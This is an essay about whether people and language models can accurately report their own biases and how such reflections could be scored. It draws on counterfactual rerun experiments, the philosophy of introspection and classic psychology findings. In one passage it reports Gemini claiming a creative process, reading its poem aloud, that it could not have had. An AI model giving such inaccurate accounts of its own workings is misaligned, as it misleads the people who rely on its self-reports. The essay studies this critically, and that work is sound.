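# Can a reasoner report its own biases, and how should such reflections be scored?

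## Biases, reflections and what a reflection claims

A bias is a consistent influence on a judgement from something that should have no bearing on it, such as a surname on a job application, the charm of a speaker or the opinion of whoever is asking. Psychologists have documented biases in people since the early 1970s, and computer scientists now find them in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One popular remedy is to have students or models look for their own assumptions and biases and write down what they find, which somebody then grades. It is hard to judge whether these reflections are accurate, in good part because it is hard to say what they claim.

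### Bias as a comparison

We can test whether a piece of information biased a judgement by comparing the judgements that the same reasoner (a person or a model) reaches with and without it. We call the information the *cue*, and repeating the decision with the cue removed or changed a *rerun*. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "bias" in nearly this way, for a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of an attribute. In one of its tests, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 ruled on 2,500 loan applications in paired versions with identical finances. It approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often.

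A difference of that kind is a bias in the ordinary, critical sense only if it is systematic and, by the standard in use, the cue should make no difference. Arcuschin and colleagues use the word descriptively and leave it to a later audit to decide whether a factor is inappropriate for the task. In their hiring test, the model QwQ-32B chose candidates for interview 4 points more often when the résumé showed stronger Spanish. For a job with Spanish-speaking customers, that may be what the employer wants. The comparison therefore needs an outside standard for what should make no difference, and two people can agree on every number and still disagree about that standard.

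Bias is systematic, unlike random error. *Cognitive debiasing 1* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013), a review of errors in medical diagnosis, describes biases as "predictable deviations from rationality". By contrast, a tired recruiter who haphazardly rejects good candidates and accepts poor ones makes many mistakes, but no cue predicts their direction. A reasoner can report little about such random errors beyond "I am unreliable", but because a bias has a source and a direction, a report of it can make specific claims that are right or wrong.

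We cannot rerun a person's decision to check it for bias. Croskerry and colleagues describe a doctor at a walk-in clinic who, near closing time, saw a 55-year-old man with constipation. The man thought a laxative would help, and the doctor prescribed a stronger one. In fact, something was compressing the nerves at the base of the man's spine, and he needed emergency surgery. They suspect, among other things, framing, meaning that the way the problem was first presented shaped how the doctor handled it. That is plausible, but no one can test it by having the same doctor repeat the evening with a patient who never mentions laxatives. Experimenters instead randomly assign people to see one version of a case or the other, then compare the averages. A model can be given both versions, each from a clean start. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate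 Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, stress that this makes it possible to identify a bias in a single decision.

The choice of the second version also affects what a difference means. Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, had Ohio State students read a speech by someone who had either praised or insulted their university. Students agreed more with the speaker who had praised it. No group read the speech without learning what the speaker was like, so the researchers concede that the gap could come from favour towards one speaker, hostility towards the other, or both.

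### What a reflection requirement looks like

Oregon State University's *Reflective Writing Rubric* has a row for "Self-Awareness" with four levels. A student who makes no attempt at self-criticism is a "Novice". One who attempts it but shows no new awareness of personal biases is "Developing", and one who questions their own biases, stereotypes and preconceptions is "Proficient". To reach "Exemplary", the student must also define "new modes of thinking as a result". A teacher can assign any of these levels from the essay alone, without checking whether the student had the bias or whether it affected a decision, so a fluent writer could score well with an inaccurate reflection.

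Language models are given similar instructions. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to think carefully about its own tendencies, biases and typical approach. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) compares methods for reducing bias in models' responses. In one of them, the model answers, then rechecks its answer and removes any bias it recognises. The method in *Enhancing Self-Correction in Large Language Models through Multi-Perspective Reflection* (2026) has the model check its own reasoning for inappropriate biases and neglected ethical points.

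A *reflection requirement* is an instruction of this sort, usually backed by marks or reward. The *bias report* is the part of the resulting text that names a cue and gives the direction or size of its effect. A reflection can lack a bias report. For example, "I recognise that my background shapes how I see others" sounds like self-scrutiny but names no cue, decision or direction.

### How a language model produces its answer and its reasons

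A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score (a *logit*) for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that govern this computation, and they normally stay the same between conversations. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular text. If a model has internal states to report on, they are in the activations, which ordinary users never see.

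Logits can show how strongly a model favours an answer, as well as which answer it favours. Christian and Mazor gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, with and without the person's race and gender, and recorded the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". This difference is the logarithm of the odds of a "yes". When race and gender were added, the average absolute change in the difference was 1.34 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with downloadable weights, and 3.85 in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. An increase of 1.34 multiplies the odds by e^1.34, or about 3.8, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of "yes" to 79 per cent.

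Many models write out some reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they give a final answer. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including the chain, so the chain can help produce the answer. It is still output, not a record of the model's activations. Arcuschin and colleagues treat it that way, and they point out that a chain may be necessary for solving a task without containing everything that influenced the result. A reflection is one step further removed from the computation, because the model generates it as new text after making the decision.

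Zeng and colleagues separate reports about behaviour from reports about internal states. "My answer would have been different without that sentence" is about behaviour, and we can check it by rerunning the model without the sentence. Checking a report about internal states, such as activations, requires looking inside the model. Most of what people want from a bias report is about behaviour.

### One hundred job applications

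Suppose a language model screens 100 job applications. Each application has two versions, which are identical except that one includes a remark that the manager likes the candidate. The employer's rule is to screen by qualifications, so the remark should make no difference. The model decides as follows.

| | Accepts with the remark | Rejects with the remark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts without the remark | 48 | 2 | 50 |
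| Rejects without the remark | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Acceptances rose from 50 to 62, a net effect of 12 percentage points. But 16 decisions changed, because 14 rejections became acceptances and 2 acceptances became rejections.

Arcuschin and colleagues also count changes in both directions, then apply McNemar's test, which checks whether the split is too uneven to be chance. If the remark were as likely to hurt an application as to help it, 16 changes would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 2 about 0.4 per cent of the time. That is good evidence if the investigator picked the cue in advance, but weaker evidence if they tried 20 cues. Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of cues tested. With 20 cues the threshold is 0.25 per cent, which this result would not meet.

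The example assumes one fixed decision per version. Real models often pick tokens partly at random, so the same application can get a yes on one run and a no on the next even when the cue hasn't changed. To deal with this, Zeng and colleagues run each version of a prompt several times and compare the most common answers. In one of their coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 used an explicit loop in two samples out of five. When the prompt also asked for helper variables with names such as "for_" and "while_", it used a loop in all five, and they recorded a change. With one more loop in the first five samples, the most common answer would have been the same for both prompts, so five runs are weak evidence in a borderline case.

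### What a reflection can claim

The model might return one candidate's file with this note: "I tend to defer to managers. The remark made me more favourable to this candidate than I should have been, so I have reassessed the application on its merits." The note makes several claims, and the truth of each depends on different facts.

*I am prone to this bias.* This claim describes a tendency over many cases. It is true in the example because the remark added 12 acceptances, and it stays true even if the remark had no effect on the file in question. It is also the easiest claim to get right without self-examination, because a reasoner that has read about deference to managers can guess that it defers too. Zeng and colleagues make the same point about accurate self-reports in general. A correct report might draw on the model's access to its own workings, on hints in the prompt, or on general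 knowledge of how language models behave, and their tests do not distinguish among these.

*This cue swayed me here* is a claim about one decision, and it is true if the model decides differently when rerun without the remark. It is true for 16 applications and false for the other 84. Of the 62 candidates the model accepts with the remark, it would have accepted 48 without it. On a looser reading, the remark also swayed the model if it changed the logits but not the decision, so the claim may be true for some of the 84 as well. People who write reflections seldom say which reading they mean. In the example, only a changed decision counts.

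A reflection may also claim a direction and a size, as in "It moved me this way, by this much." The remark hurt two of the candidates. If the model reported a boost in those cases, it would have the cue right but the direction wrong, even though the report matched its general tendency. Size is harder to score. A single yes-or-no decision either changes or stays the same, so "12 points" can only describe the whole set of applications. Measuring the effect on one application requires looking at the logits or at acceptance rates over repeated runs. Even for the whole set, there are two correct figures, a net effect of 12 and a count of 16 changed decisions, so the scorer has to specify which one counts.

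The claim *I have corrected for it* introduces a third decision, the revised one, and the test is whether it matches the decision the model would have made without the remark. A changed decision alone doesn't show that the bias was corrected. Suppose the model knows that it accepts 12 candidates too many and withdraws 12 acceptances, all from people it would have accepted without the remark. The total is back to 50 and the net effect is zero. But the 14 acceptances that the remark caused still stand, and 14 candidates (the original 2 and the new 12) are now rejected who would have been accepted without the remark. The number of decisions that differ from those made without the remark has risen from 16 to 28.

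Christian and Mazor found a real case of this. When they told two models to ignore race and gender, the differences between groups mostly shrank. But the models' answers ended up further, on average, from the ones they gave without information about race and gender. The average distance rose from 1.34 to 2.49 logits for Qwen and from 3.85 to 4.64 for GPT-4.1.

### From noticing a bias to removing it

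In *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (2002), Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke imagine a law partner, Ms. Green, who interviews a young African-American lawyer, finds him arrogant and argues against hiring him. She then wonders whether his race influenced her. They call what may have happened *mental contamination*, which Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke defined in 1994 as unconscious or uncontrollable processing that leads to a judgement the person does not want. On the 1994 account, Ms. Green can undo the influence only if she notices it, knows its direction and size, wants to correct it, and has enough control over her judgement to do so.

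Petty and colleagues give a close variant of these conditions, in which the person needs a theory of the direction and size of the bias. People therefore adjust for the bias they believe they have, whatever the real bias was. A bias report is a statement of such a theory. Even if the report is right about the cue, the direction and the size, the judgement can stay just as biased if the reasoner lacks the motive or the ability to adjust.

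People's first failure is often not noticing a bias, and this can happen even when they think carefully. Petty and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on advertising in which a pleasant mood made students favour a product whether or not they had reason to think hard about it. Those who thought hard had more favourable thoughts when they were in a pleasant mood. People can also perceive a bias that is not there. In the second study of the 1998 paper, students with good reason to weigh a speech carefully gave almost the same ratings whether the speaker was likable (9.00, on a scale from −16 to 16) or not (8.43). When the researchers told other students with the same reason for care not to let their feelings about the speaker affect their ratings, the dislikable speaker became the more persuasive one. The study had only 56 students across eight conditions, so the size of that reversal is uncertain.

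Correcting for a bias in the wrong direction can be worse than not correcting at all. If Ms. Green had gone easy on the candidate for fear of seeming prejudiced, an adjustment in his favour would add to the distortion. People also misjudge the size of a bias, and these errors are easier to see. Bet On It's blog post *Overcoming Bias* quotes Wilson and Brekke's summary of experiments on forewarning people about a bias. In some, awareness removed the bias, while in others people adjusted too little, too much, or not at all. In one of their cases, people who have just been led to think about kindness rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. Once they realise where the idea came from, they tend to rate the stranger as *less* kind than normal.

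The second speech study produced evidence on motive by accident. Partway through it, the University of Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State, and the speaker in the experiment had ties to Michigan. Students who took part after the match heard the same warning as everyone else, but they reported making much less effort to set aside their feelings about the speaker (4.9 on an 11-point scale, compared with 7.5 before the match). The instruction to be unbiased had no effect on their opinions.

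Ability is the hardest link to isolate, since a correction may fail only because the reasoner is wrong about the bias's direction or size. One of Christian and Mazor's conditions comes close to isolating it, because the model doesn't have to estimate either. They added a second version of the case to the conversation, below the original, with race and gender removed, and told the model to answer as if it had seen only that version. The differences between groups were no longer detectable, but the answers were still 3.81 logits from the blind answers for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1, in both cases further away than with no instruction.

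## What examining one's own thinking could consist of

A recruiter who writes "I was swayed by the manager's remark" might have found this out in several ways, or might only have guessed. Philosophers disagree about how people know their own minds, and this matters for bias reports because some of the methods they describe could not reveal a bias, however carefully the recruiter used them.

Looking into one's own mind is usually called *introspection*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), nearly all philosophers agree that introspection is a way of learning only about one's own mental states, and only current or very recent ones. Many add that it must be fairly direct, detect a state that already existed, or take some special effort. Few would say that you introspect when you see your face in a mirror and realise that you are angry.

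The recruiter's "I was swayed" fits this description badly because it is about what caused a decision, whereas "I feel warmly towards this candidate" describes a state the recruiter could be in right now. If the recruiter writes the sentence a week later, it is also too late to count as introspection in the strict sense. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people lack special access to the causes of their behaviour, but they still thought people could know their attitudes and current sensations with "near certainty".

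### Four accounts of self-knowledge

In 1968, the Australian philosopher David Armstrong described introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain". The scan detects a mental state, such as a pain, and produces a separate state, the awareness of that pain. Because the link between them is only causal, the scan can fail, much as eyesight can. In the recruiter's case, it might detect a moment of relief that the manager liked the candidate. That would be evidence, but it would not show that the relief changed the decision, since the recruiter might have felt it and still accepted the candidate on qualifications alone.

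Alvin Goldman's objection to a later theory of this type makes the problem worse. Whether a state is a belief or a desire depends partly on what it causes, and Goldman doubts that a simple scanner could detect such causal facts. The same doubt applies to whether a remark tipped a decision, since that is also a causal fact.

In *How we know our own minds*, Peter Carruthers (2009) argued that people know their own beliefs and desires by applying to themselves the abilities they use to read other people's minds, rather than through an inner sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes his later version, in which a single system takes in sensory data and interprets them in light of the situation and background knowledge. On this account, the recruiter might reason: "I read the remark just before I decided. People like to please their managers. I rejected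 two candidates with more experience. So the remark probably swayed me."

This reasoning can identify a cause, because people infer the causes of one another's behaviour in the same way. But it is only as good as the evidence and the theory of behaviour it relies on, and a colleague with the same files could do much of it equally well. The recruiter has some extra evidence, such as feelings and inner speech. In 1949, Gilbert Ryle compared this to eavesdropping on our own silent monologues. A language model with a visible chain of thought lacks even this advantage, since anyone can read the chain.

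Self-interpretation can also use imagination. In an example from Krista Lawlor, a woman stands by her son's crib and finds herself thinking "have another". She does not know whether this is a real wish or a daydream, so she imagines holding a newborn, notices that imagining it makes her happy, and concludes that she wants another child. The recruiter could likewise imagine the application without the remark. But the imagined judgment may not match the one the recruiter would make after actually reading the application without it. Christian and Mazor found such a mismatch when they told models to answer as if they had not seen a person's race and gender.

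Alex Byrne starts from an observation by Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about world affairs, not about yourself. Byrne turns this into a rule of inference:

*p*, therefore I believe that *p*.

Inferring that I believe something from the fact that it is true looks like a terrible argument, because many things are true that I don't believe. Matthew Boyle objects that the inference would not seem reasonable to the person making it. Byrne answers that nobody reasons from a premise they don't believe, so anyone who makes the inference ends up with a correct report of their belief.

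A recruiter who applies the rule to the job application would reason, "This candidate is good enough to interview, therefore I believe that she is good enough to interview." That is correct, but it doesn't explain why the recruiter believes it. If the remark swayed the first verdict, it will probably sway the verdict again when the recruiter rereads the same page. The recruiter may then take the agreement between the two verdicts as confirmation.

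Covering up the remark before looking again raises a different difficulty. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, argues that considering the question afresh may create a new belief rather than reveal the old one. This is a defect for someone who wants to know what they already believed, but closer to an advantage for someone looking for a bias, who needs a fresh verdict to compare with the old one. However, the evidence of bias comes from that comparison, and a recruiter who has already read the remark cannot be sure that it didn't influence the second verdict.

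Richard Moran also thinks that people can find out what they believe by considering the reasons for and against a belief, but he explains this by saying that believing is something a person does and must answer for. He argues that people could not think rationally at all without a right to assume that their attitudes follow their reasons. In his view, people are alienated from their own beliefs if they have to work them out from clues, as they would a stranger's.

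On this view, a recruiter who thinks "I was swayed by the manager's remark" is true ought to decide again, on grounds they are willing to defend, rather than only record the influence. But Moran's method is a poor way to find a bias, because it assumes that the judgement followed the reasons, which is what is in doubt. The recruiter will sincerely cite the candidate's experience and references whether or not these made the difference. Victoria McGeer's related view fits commitments about future behaviour better than reports of past bias. She compares people who describe themselves to a driver, who can make it true that the car is going where they say. Saying "I don't let managers' opinions affect my screening" might help the recruiter make it true of future applications, but it is not evidence of how they screened earlier ones.

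Of these methods, only self-interpretation deals directly with causes. Still, the accounts can be compatible, since some philosophers think people know different mental states in different ways. The recruiter might notice the relief by inner observation, infer its effect, and then take responsibility by deciding again.

Inference can also produce false confessions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kate trusts her mother, but her therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother, and she believes him. A student who has just heard a lecture on bias could likewise confess to a bias they don't have.

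### Kornblith's case against reflection

Suppose the recruiter does reflect and concludes that the remark had no influence. The wish to seem fair could have biased that conclusion too. Hilary Kornblith develops this worry in his book *On Reflection* (2012). According to the review *On Reflection, by Hilary Kornblith*, he holds that reflection is the same kind of thing as unreflective thought, and so is no more valuable.

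Laurence BonJour held that a belief is justified only if the believer has reflected on it and found it sound. One of Kornblith's objections is that this leads to an infinite regress, because the finding that a belief is sound is another belief, which needs its own reflection. In a passage Smithies quotes in *Reflection On*, Kornblith concludes that "No amount of reflective scrutiny is enough", since wherever a person stops, the last check has not itself been checked.

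Smithies avoids the regress by not requiring anyone to carry out the checks. On his account, a belief is justified if it *would* survive reflection by an idealised version of the person who has the same evidence and reflects well. It must also survive on the grounds for which the person actually holds it. This resembles the test for a bias. If the recruiter accepted a candidate because of the remark, the belief behind that decision fails, even if the recruiter could later find good grounds for it. But this account only defines a sound judgement, and real recruiters still need a way to recognise one.

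Kornblith also argues from psychology. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, lays out the steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Reflection is valuable only if it is reliable.
2. It is reliable only if people can usually tell what their own beliefs rest on.
3. Psychology shows that they cannot.
4. So reflection has little or no value.

Ambardekar accepts the psychological claims for the sake of argument but rejects step 2. In one of Kornblith's own cases, a juror stops to consider whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict. The juror is reflecting on the evidence, not on their own mind. The recruiter can likewise ask whether a manager liking a candidate is a good reason to interview them, answer no, and decide based on the rest of the file.

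This seems right as a defence of reflection, which may well lead to better decisions, but it doesn't show that a bias report is accurate. A bias report is a claim about whether a cue made a difference, and the recruiter who sets the remark aside as a bad reason still hasn't learned whether it had already made one. Someone who wants an accurate report has to meet the requirement in step 2, at least for the cue in question.

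Kornblith's other psychological argument is that reflection seldom changes people's minds for the better. Ambardekar agrees that reflection is worth little unless it does this, but replies that the evidence concerns people who reflect alone. People who argue a question through with others may do better. Those others are also fallible, but they can help because they may make different mistakes.

Suppose a recruiter gets 16 applications in 100 wrong, and a colleague also gets 16 wrong, independently. Both will be wrong about the same application 2.6 per cent of the time (0.16 × 0.16), so more than 13 of the recruiter's 16 errors will show up as disagreements. A disagreement doesn't show who is right, since the colleague will wrongly dispute about as many good decisions. A third independent opinion can break the tie, and the majority of three will be wrong about 7 times in 100. But if the remark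 is on the page each time and causes the same errors in all three people, the majority will be wrong 16 times in 100, as often as the recruiter alone.

So a check can reduce errors without being a superior kind of thinking or having a further check on top of it. The regress matters much less to an employer who wants fewer bad decisions than to someone who wants every belief to rest on a justified reflection. But the check's errors have to be at least partly independent of the errors in the original judgment. A colleague who sees the file with the remark removed will usually be a more independent check than the same recruiter thinking harder.

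### What evidence of bias should do to confidence

Thomas Kelly, in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), warns that looking inward and finding no bias is poor evidence of being unbiased, since a biased judgement can seem fair to the person making it. Nathan Ballantyne's *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015) discusses people who hold on to their opinion in a disagreement by dismissing the other side as biased. To do this reasonably, they need grounds for thinking that they are less biased. Feeling that they have been fair is weak support, because the other side usually feels the same.

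Evidence of a bias should lower a reasoner's confidence mostly in the judgements that the bias favours, but it doesn't necessarily justify reversing them. In the example of the 100 applications, the model accepted 62 candidates when the remark was present, and would have accepted 48 of those without it. Given only these figures, it should assign a 77 per cent chance that any one acceptance would stand without the remark. For any one rejection the chance is 95 per cent, because 36 of the 38 would stand. Reversing all 62 acceptances would undo the 14 that the remark caused, but also the 48 that it did not.

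### Definitions of introspection for language models

Researchers have had to decide what would count as introspection in a language model that has read many human descriptions of it. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) deliberately set a low bar. They count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

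They apply this definition to two cases. In the first, Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then claimed that its creative process had included reading the poem aloud several times. It could not have done that, and they conclude that it was imitating the way human writers talk. In the second, Gemini estimated its own *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. It correctly inferred from its consistent, unsurprising recent responses that the setting was "relatively low". They accept this case because the setting had affected the text, which in turn affected the report.

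This lighter standard is close to Carruthers's picture of self-knowledge. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think it counts too much as introspection. If an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can correctly report a fever and meet the standard even though he has only read a thermometer.

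Song and colleagues require *privileged access*. A process is introspection only if it gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to an outsider without special knowledge of the situation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behaviour. Song and colleagues use this stricter rule because, if a model only infers its state from evidence that everyone has, asking the model is no better than asking an outside evaluator. In their tests, models that had to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting.

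A long reflection on the manager's remark could fail the test even if it were always right, because an outsider might get an equally reliable answer with less computation. An outsider who suspects the remark can delete it and run the model again. For a 500-token application, that means processing about 500 tokens, plus one for the answer. A 600-token reflection takes at least as much computation, because a model does roughly the same amount for each token it reads or writes. A one-word report would have a better chance of passing, and so would a report that named a cue the outsider had no reason to suspect.

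Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, proposes four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: the description of the internal state is correct.
- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training.
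- *Internality*: the influence does not pass through text that the model has already written. Gemini's temperature estimate fails here.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers the fact about its own state internally before or while it reports it.

The last criterion is that the model must recognise something about itself before it reports it. Researchers might stimulate a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It begins with the usual words, "I am thinking about", and the stimulation leads it to say "love" next. The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model recognised nothing about itself before the word appeared. The blog post *Introspection or entropy?* makes a similar point with a thermometer, whose reading is accurate and causally dependent on the state of its sensor. Lindsey concedes that the experiments give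 only indirect evidence of metacognitive representations.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) require more than privileged access for introspection in the strong sense. They reserve the term for a *second-order* process, meaning a computation that takes as its input a representation of another computation in the same system. An answer doesn't qualify just because it depends on the model's activations, since everything a language model does depends on them. A model also uses its activations to judge whether a text is positive or negative, and nobody calls that introspection.

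Inner monitoring of the kind Armstrong described should be separable from ordinary processing. It might use its own circuits, and it should fail in its own way, for example by attaching the wrong level of confidence to a correct answer. Singh and colleagues focus on the claim that models have something like this, and argue that researchers have to look inside the model to establish it because behaviour alone is not enough. They accept that there are other accounts, including those of Carruthers and Byrne, but consider the inferential kind of self-knowledge comparatively easy for a model to achieve.

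The differences show up when a model correctly reports that the manager's remark swayed it.

| Definition | What it requires | A correct report that would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Accuracy and a causal link from state to report | The model confesses to every influence anyone mentions |
| Song and colleagues | Better reliability than an outsider has at the same or lower cost | Another model guesses equally well from the application |
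| Lindsey | Accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation | The model infers the influence from its own chain of thought |
| Singh and colleagues | A separate second-order process, as well as privileged access | The same processing that produced the decision also produces the report |

### Whether a credible bias report needs introspection

A bias report is accurate if it correctly describes the bias's influence, and introspective if it comes from the right sort of process. A report can be accurate without being introspective, but whether an introspective report can be inaccurate depends on the definition. Lindsey makes accuracy part of introspection, as do Comșa and Shanahan. Song and colleagues require only that the process be more reliable than an outsider's, so it can sometimes produce a wrong report, and no single report can show that a model has such a process.

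A rerun can show that a report is accurate, whatever the report's source. Suppose the screening model has read that assistants tend to defer to people in charge, and for that reason alone writes that managers' remarks probably influence it. The employer tests 100 pairs of applications, finds the net effect of 12 acceptances, and starts deleting such remarks before the model sees them. The report was true and useful, even though the model did not introspect. Song and colleagues would point out that another model could have made the same suggestion, but that is no reason for the employer to ignore it. A bias report can therefore be credible without introspection if it describes a general tendency that someone can test.

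A report inferred from general knowledge is much weaker on individual decisions. Using only that knowledge, the model cannot distinguish the 14 acceptances that the remark caused from the 48 that it did not, so it can only give each of the 62 the same 23 per cent chance that the remark caused it. The model could improve on that by noticing which candidates were borderline, but so could anyone else who read the applications. It would also get the direction of the effect wrong for the two candidates whom the remark hurt.

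General knowledge also covers only biases that people have already thought of. Few would guess that a hiring model favours candidates with stronger Spanish, as Arcuschin and colleagues found with QwQ-32B. A report based on general knowledge may not change when the model does. If the developer retrained the screening model so that remarks no longer affected it, the model might still report deference because books describe that bias. The report would then not be grounded, and this could go unnoticed for a long time if nobody repeated the test.

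Introspection would be most valuable where nobody can rerun the decision, as with the doctor who prescribed a laxative near closing time. Only the doctor could supply the missing information, but no one could check the doctor's report. The best reason to believe it would be a record of accurate reports in cases that could be checked.

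## How accurately people report their own biases

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested people's explanations of their own judgements by varying a cue and then asking people what influenced their judgement. People are often wrong, especially when the real influence seems too trivial to matter. They are much more accurate about how they weighed factors they meant to consider.

### Stockings, detergent and a power saw

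Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by chose the best-quality pair from four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

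In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked to name, for example, a detergent. Learning a related pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected word (here, Tide) from 10 to 20 per cent, averaged over eight such words. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said, for example, that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

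People also blamed things that had no detectable effect on their judgments. Some students watched a short documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise did not detectably change their ratings of the film, yet 55 per cent of them said it had lowered at least one rating. Other students watched the film out of focus, which had no detectable effect either, but only 27 per cent of them blamed the poor focus.

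Some people got cause and effect backwards. Students watched an interview with a teacher with a European accent, who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, while most of those who saw the warm version found them attractive. The students who saw the cold version insisted that these features had made them dislike him, and denied that disliking him had affected how they rated the features.

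Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people are asked whether a cue influenced them, they judge whether it is a plausible cause, using theories picked up from their culture or experience. A power saw seems a more plausible reason for not enjoying a film than the position of a pair of stockings does for thinking it well made. On this account, a report can still be right if the theory happens to fit the case.

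The two psychologists also list weaknesses in their evidence. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The cues may have had only a small, deciding effect, so people could have been right that something else mattered more. The psychologists also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the error rates are not typical of everyday life. They picked poorly, however, since most of the cues they expected to influence people had no effect.

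### Observers who guessed

If people's reports come from shared theories, someone who never made the judgement should give much the same answers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with women who read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and said how these factors had influenced each rating. Observers who had not read the file guessed how such facts would influence them.

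The table shows the correlations Nisbett and Wilson report. A correlation of 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

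The readers were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows that academic credentials are supposed to count. But the observers were just as accurate (0.98), so the readers' accuracy is no evidence that they had looked into their own minds. On the other three judgements, the readers and observers made much the same mistakes. These shared mistakes are more informative than the shared accuracy, because two people can reach the right answer by different routes, but real self-observation would be unlikely to reproduce a stranger's mistakes.

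Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a correct report as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. Song and colleagues apply a similar but stricter rule to language models, requiring privileged access.

The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is based on only five factors, so a measured correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. The researchers also compared average reports with average effects. Each woman read only one version of the file, so the researchers could not tell how the applicant's looks had affected any particular reader. A reader who correctly said that the looks had not affected her would have seemed mistaken if they had affected the average reader. Critics soon objected to the statistical tests too, and a reanalysis of this experiment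 found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

### The bias blind spot

Someone who cannot say what swayed a particular decision might still know how prone to bias they are in general. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, had 24 Stanford students read descriptions of eight biases and rate from 1 to 9 how strongly they and the average American showed each one. They gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. The next year's class compared themselves with their classmates, and the gap was smaller, with ratings of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates.

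These surveys show that the group's ratings can't all be right, but not which students were wrong. In a second study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The researchers then told those 79 that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this, and asked how the most objective measures available would rate them. Only 19 said "less favourably". If the 91 were typical of their university, no more than about half could have been better than the typical student, so at least 33 of the 79 had overrated themselves.

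In the third study, 20 pairs of students took a "social intelligence" test, and the experimenter randomly gave one student in each pair a high score and the other a low score. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test more valid. The students in these pairs then read a description of this self-serving tendency and rated how much each student's score had influenced that student's opinion of the test. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the influence at 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves, so they admitted to some bias but saw less of it in themselves.

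One explanation is the *introspection illusion*. According to Pronin (2007), people rely heavily on introspection when they assess their own bias, even though bias tends to operate outside awareness. They find no biased thoughts and conclude that they are unbiased. They can't observe other people's thoughts, so they judge others by their behaviour. In an experiment by Pronin and Kugler, described in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022), people reported relying more on introspection when judging themselves and more on how people generally behave when judging others. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is itself self-reported, so it depends on people knowing how they made their judgements.

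Mandel and colleagues found the blind spot again in 1,057 Americans and Canadians, but their results gave more support to another explanation. The questionnaires tell participants that a bias is common and then ask about the average person. Participants who believe this will give the average person a high rating, but they learn nothing specific about themselves. In the first experiment, 74 per cent of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale and 50 per cent rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more than ratings of others, as this explanation predicts, but they would also vary more if people knew something about how they actually differ from one another.

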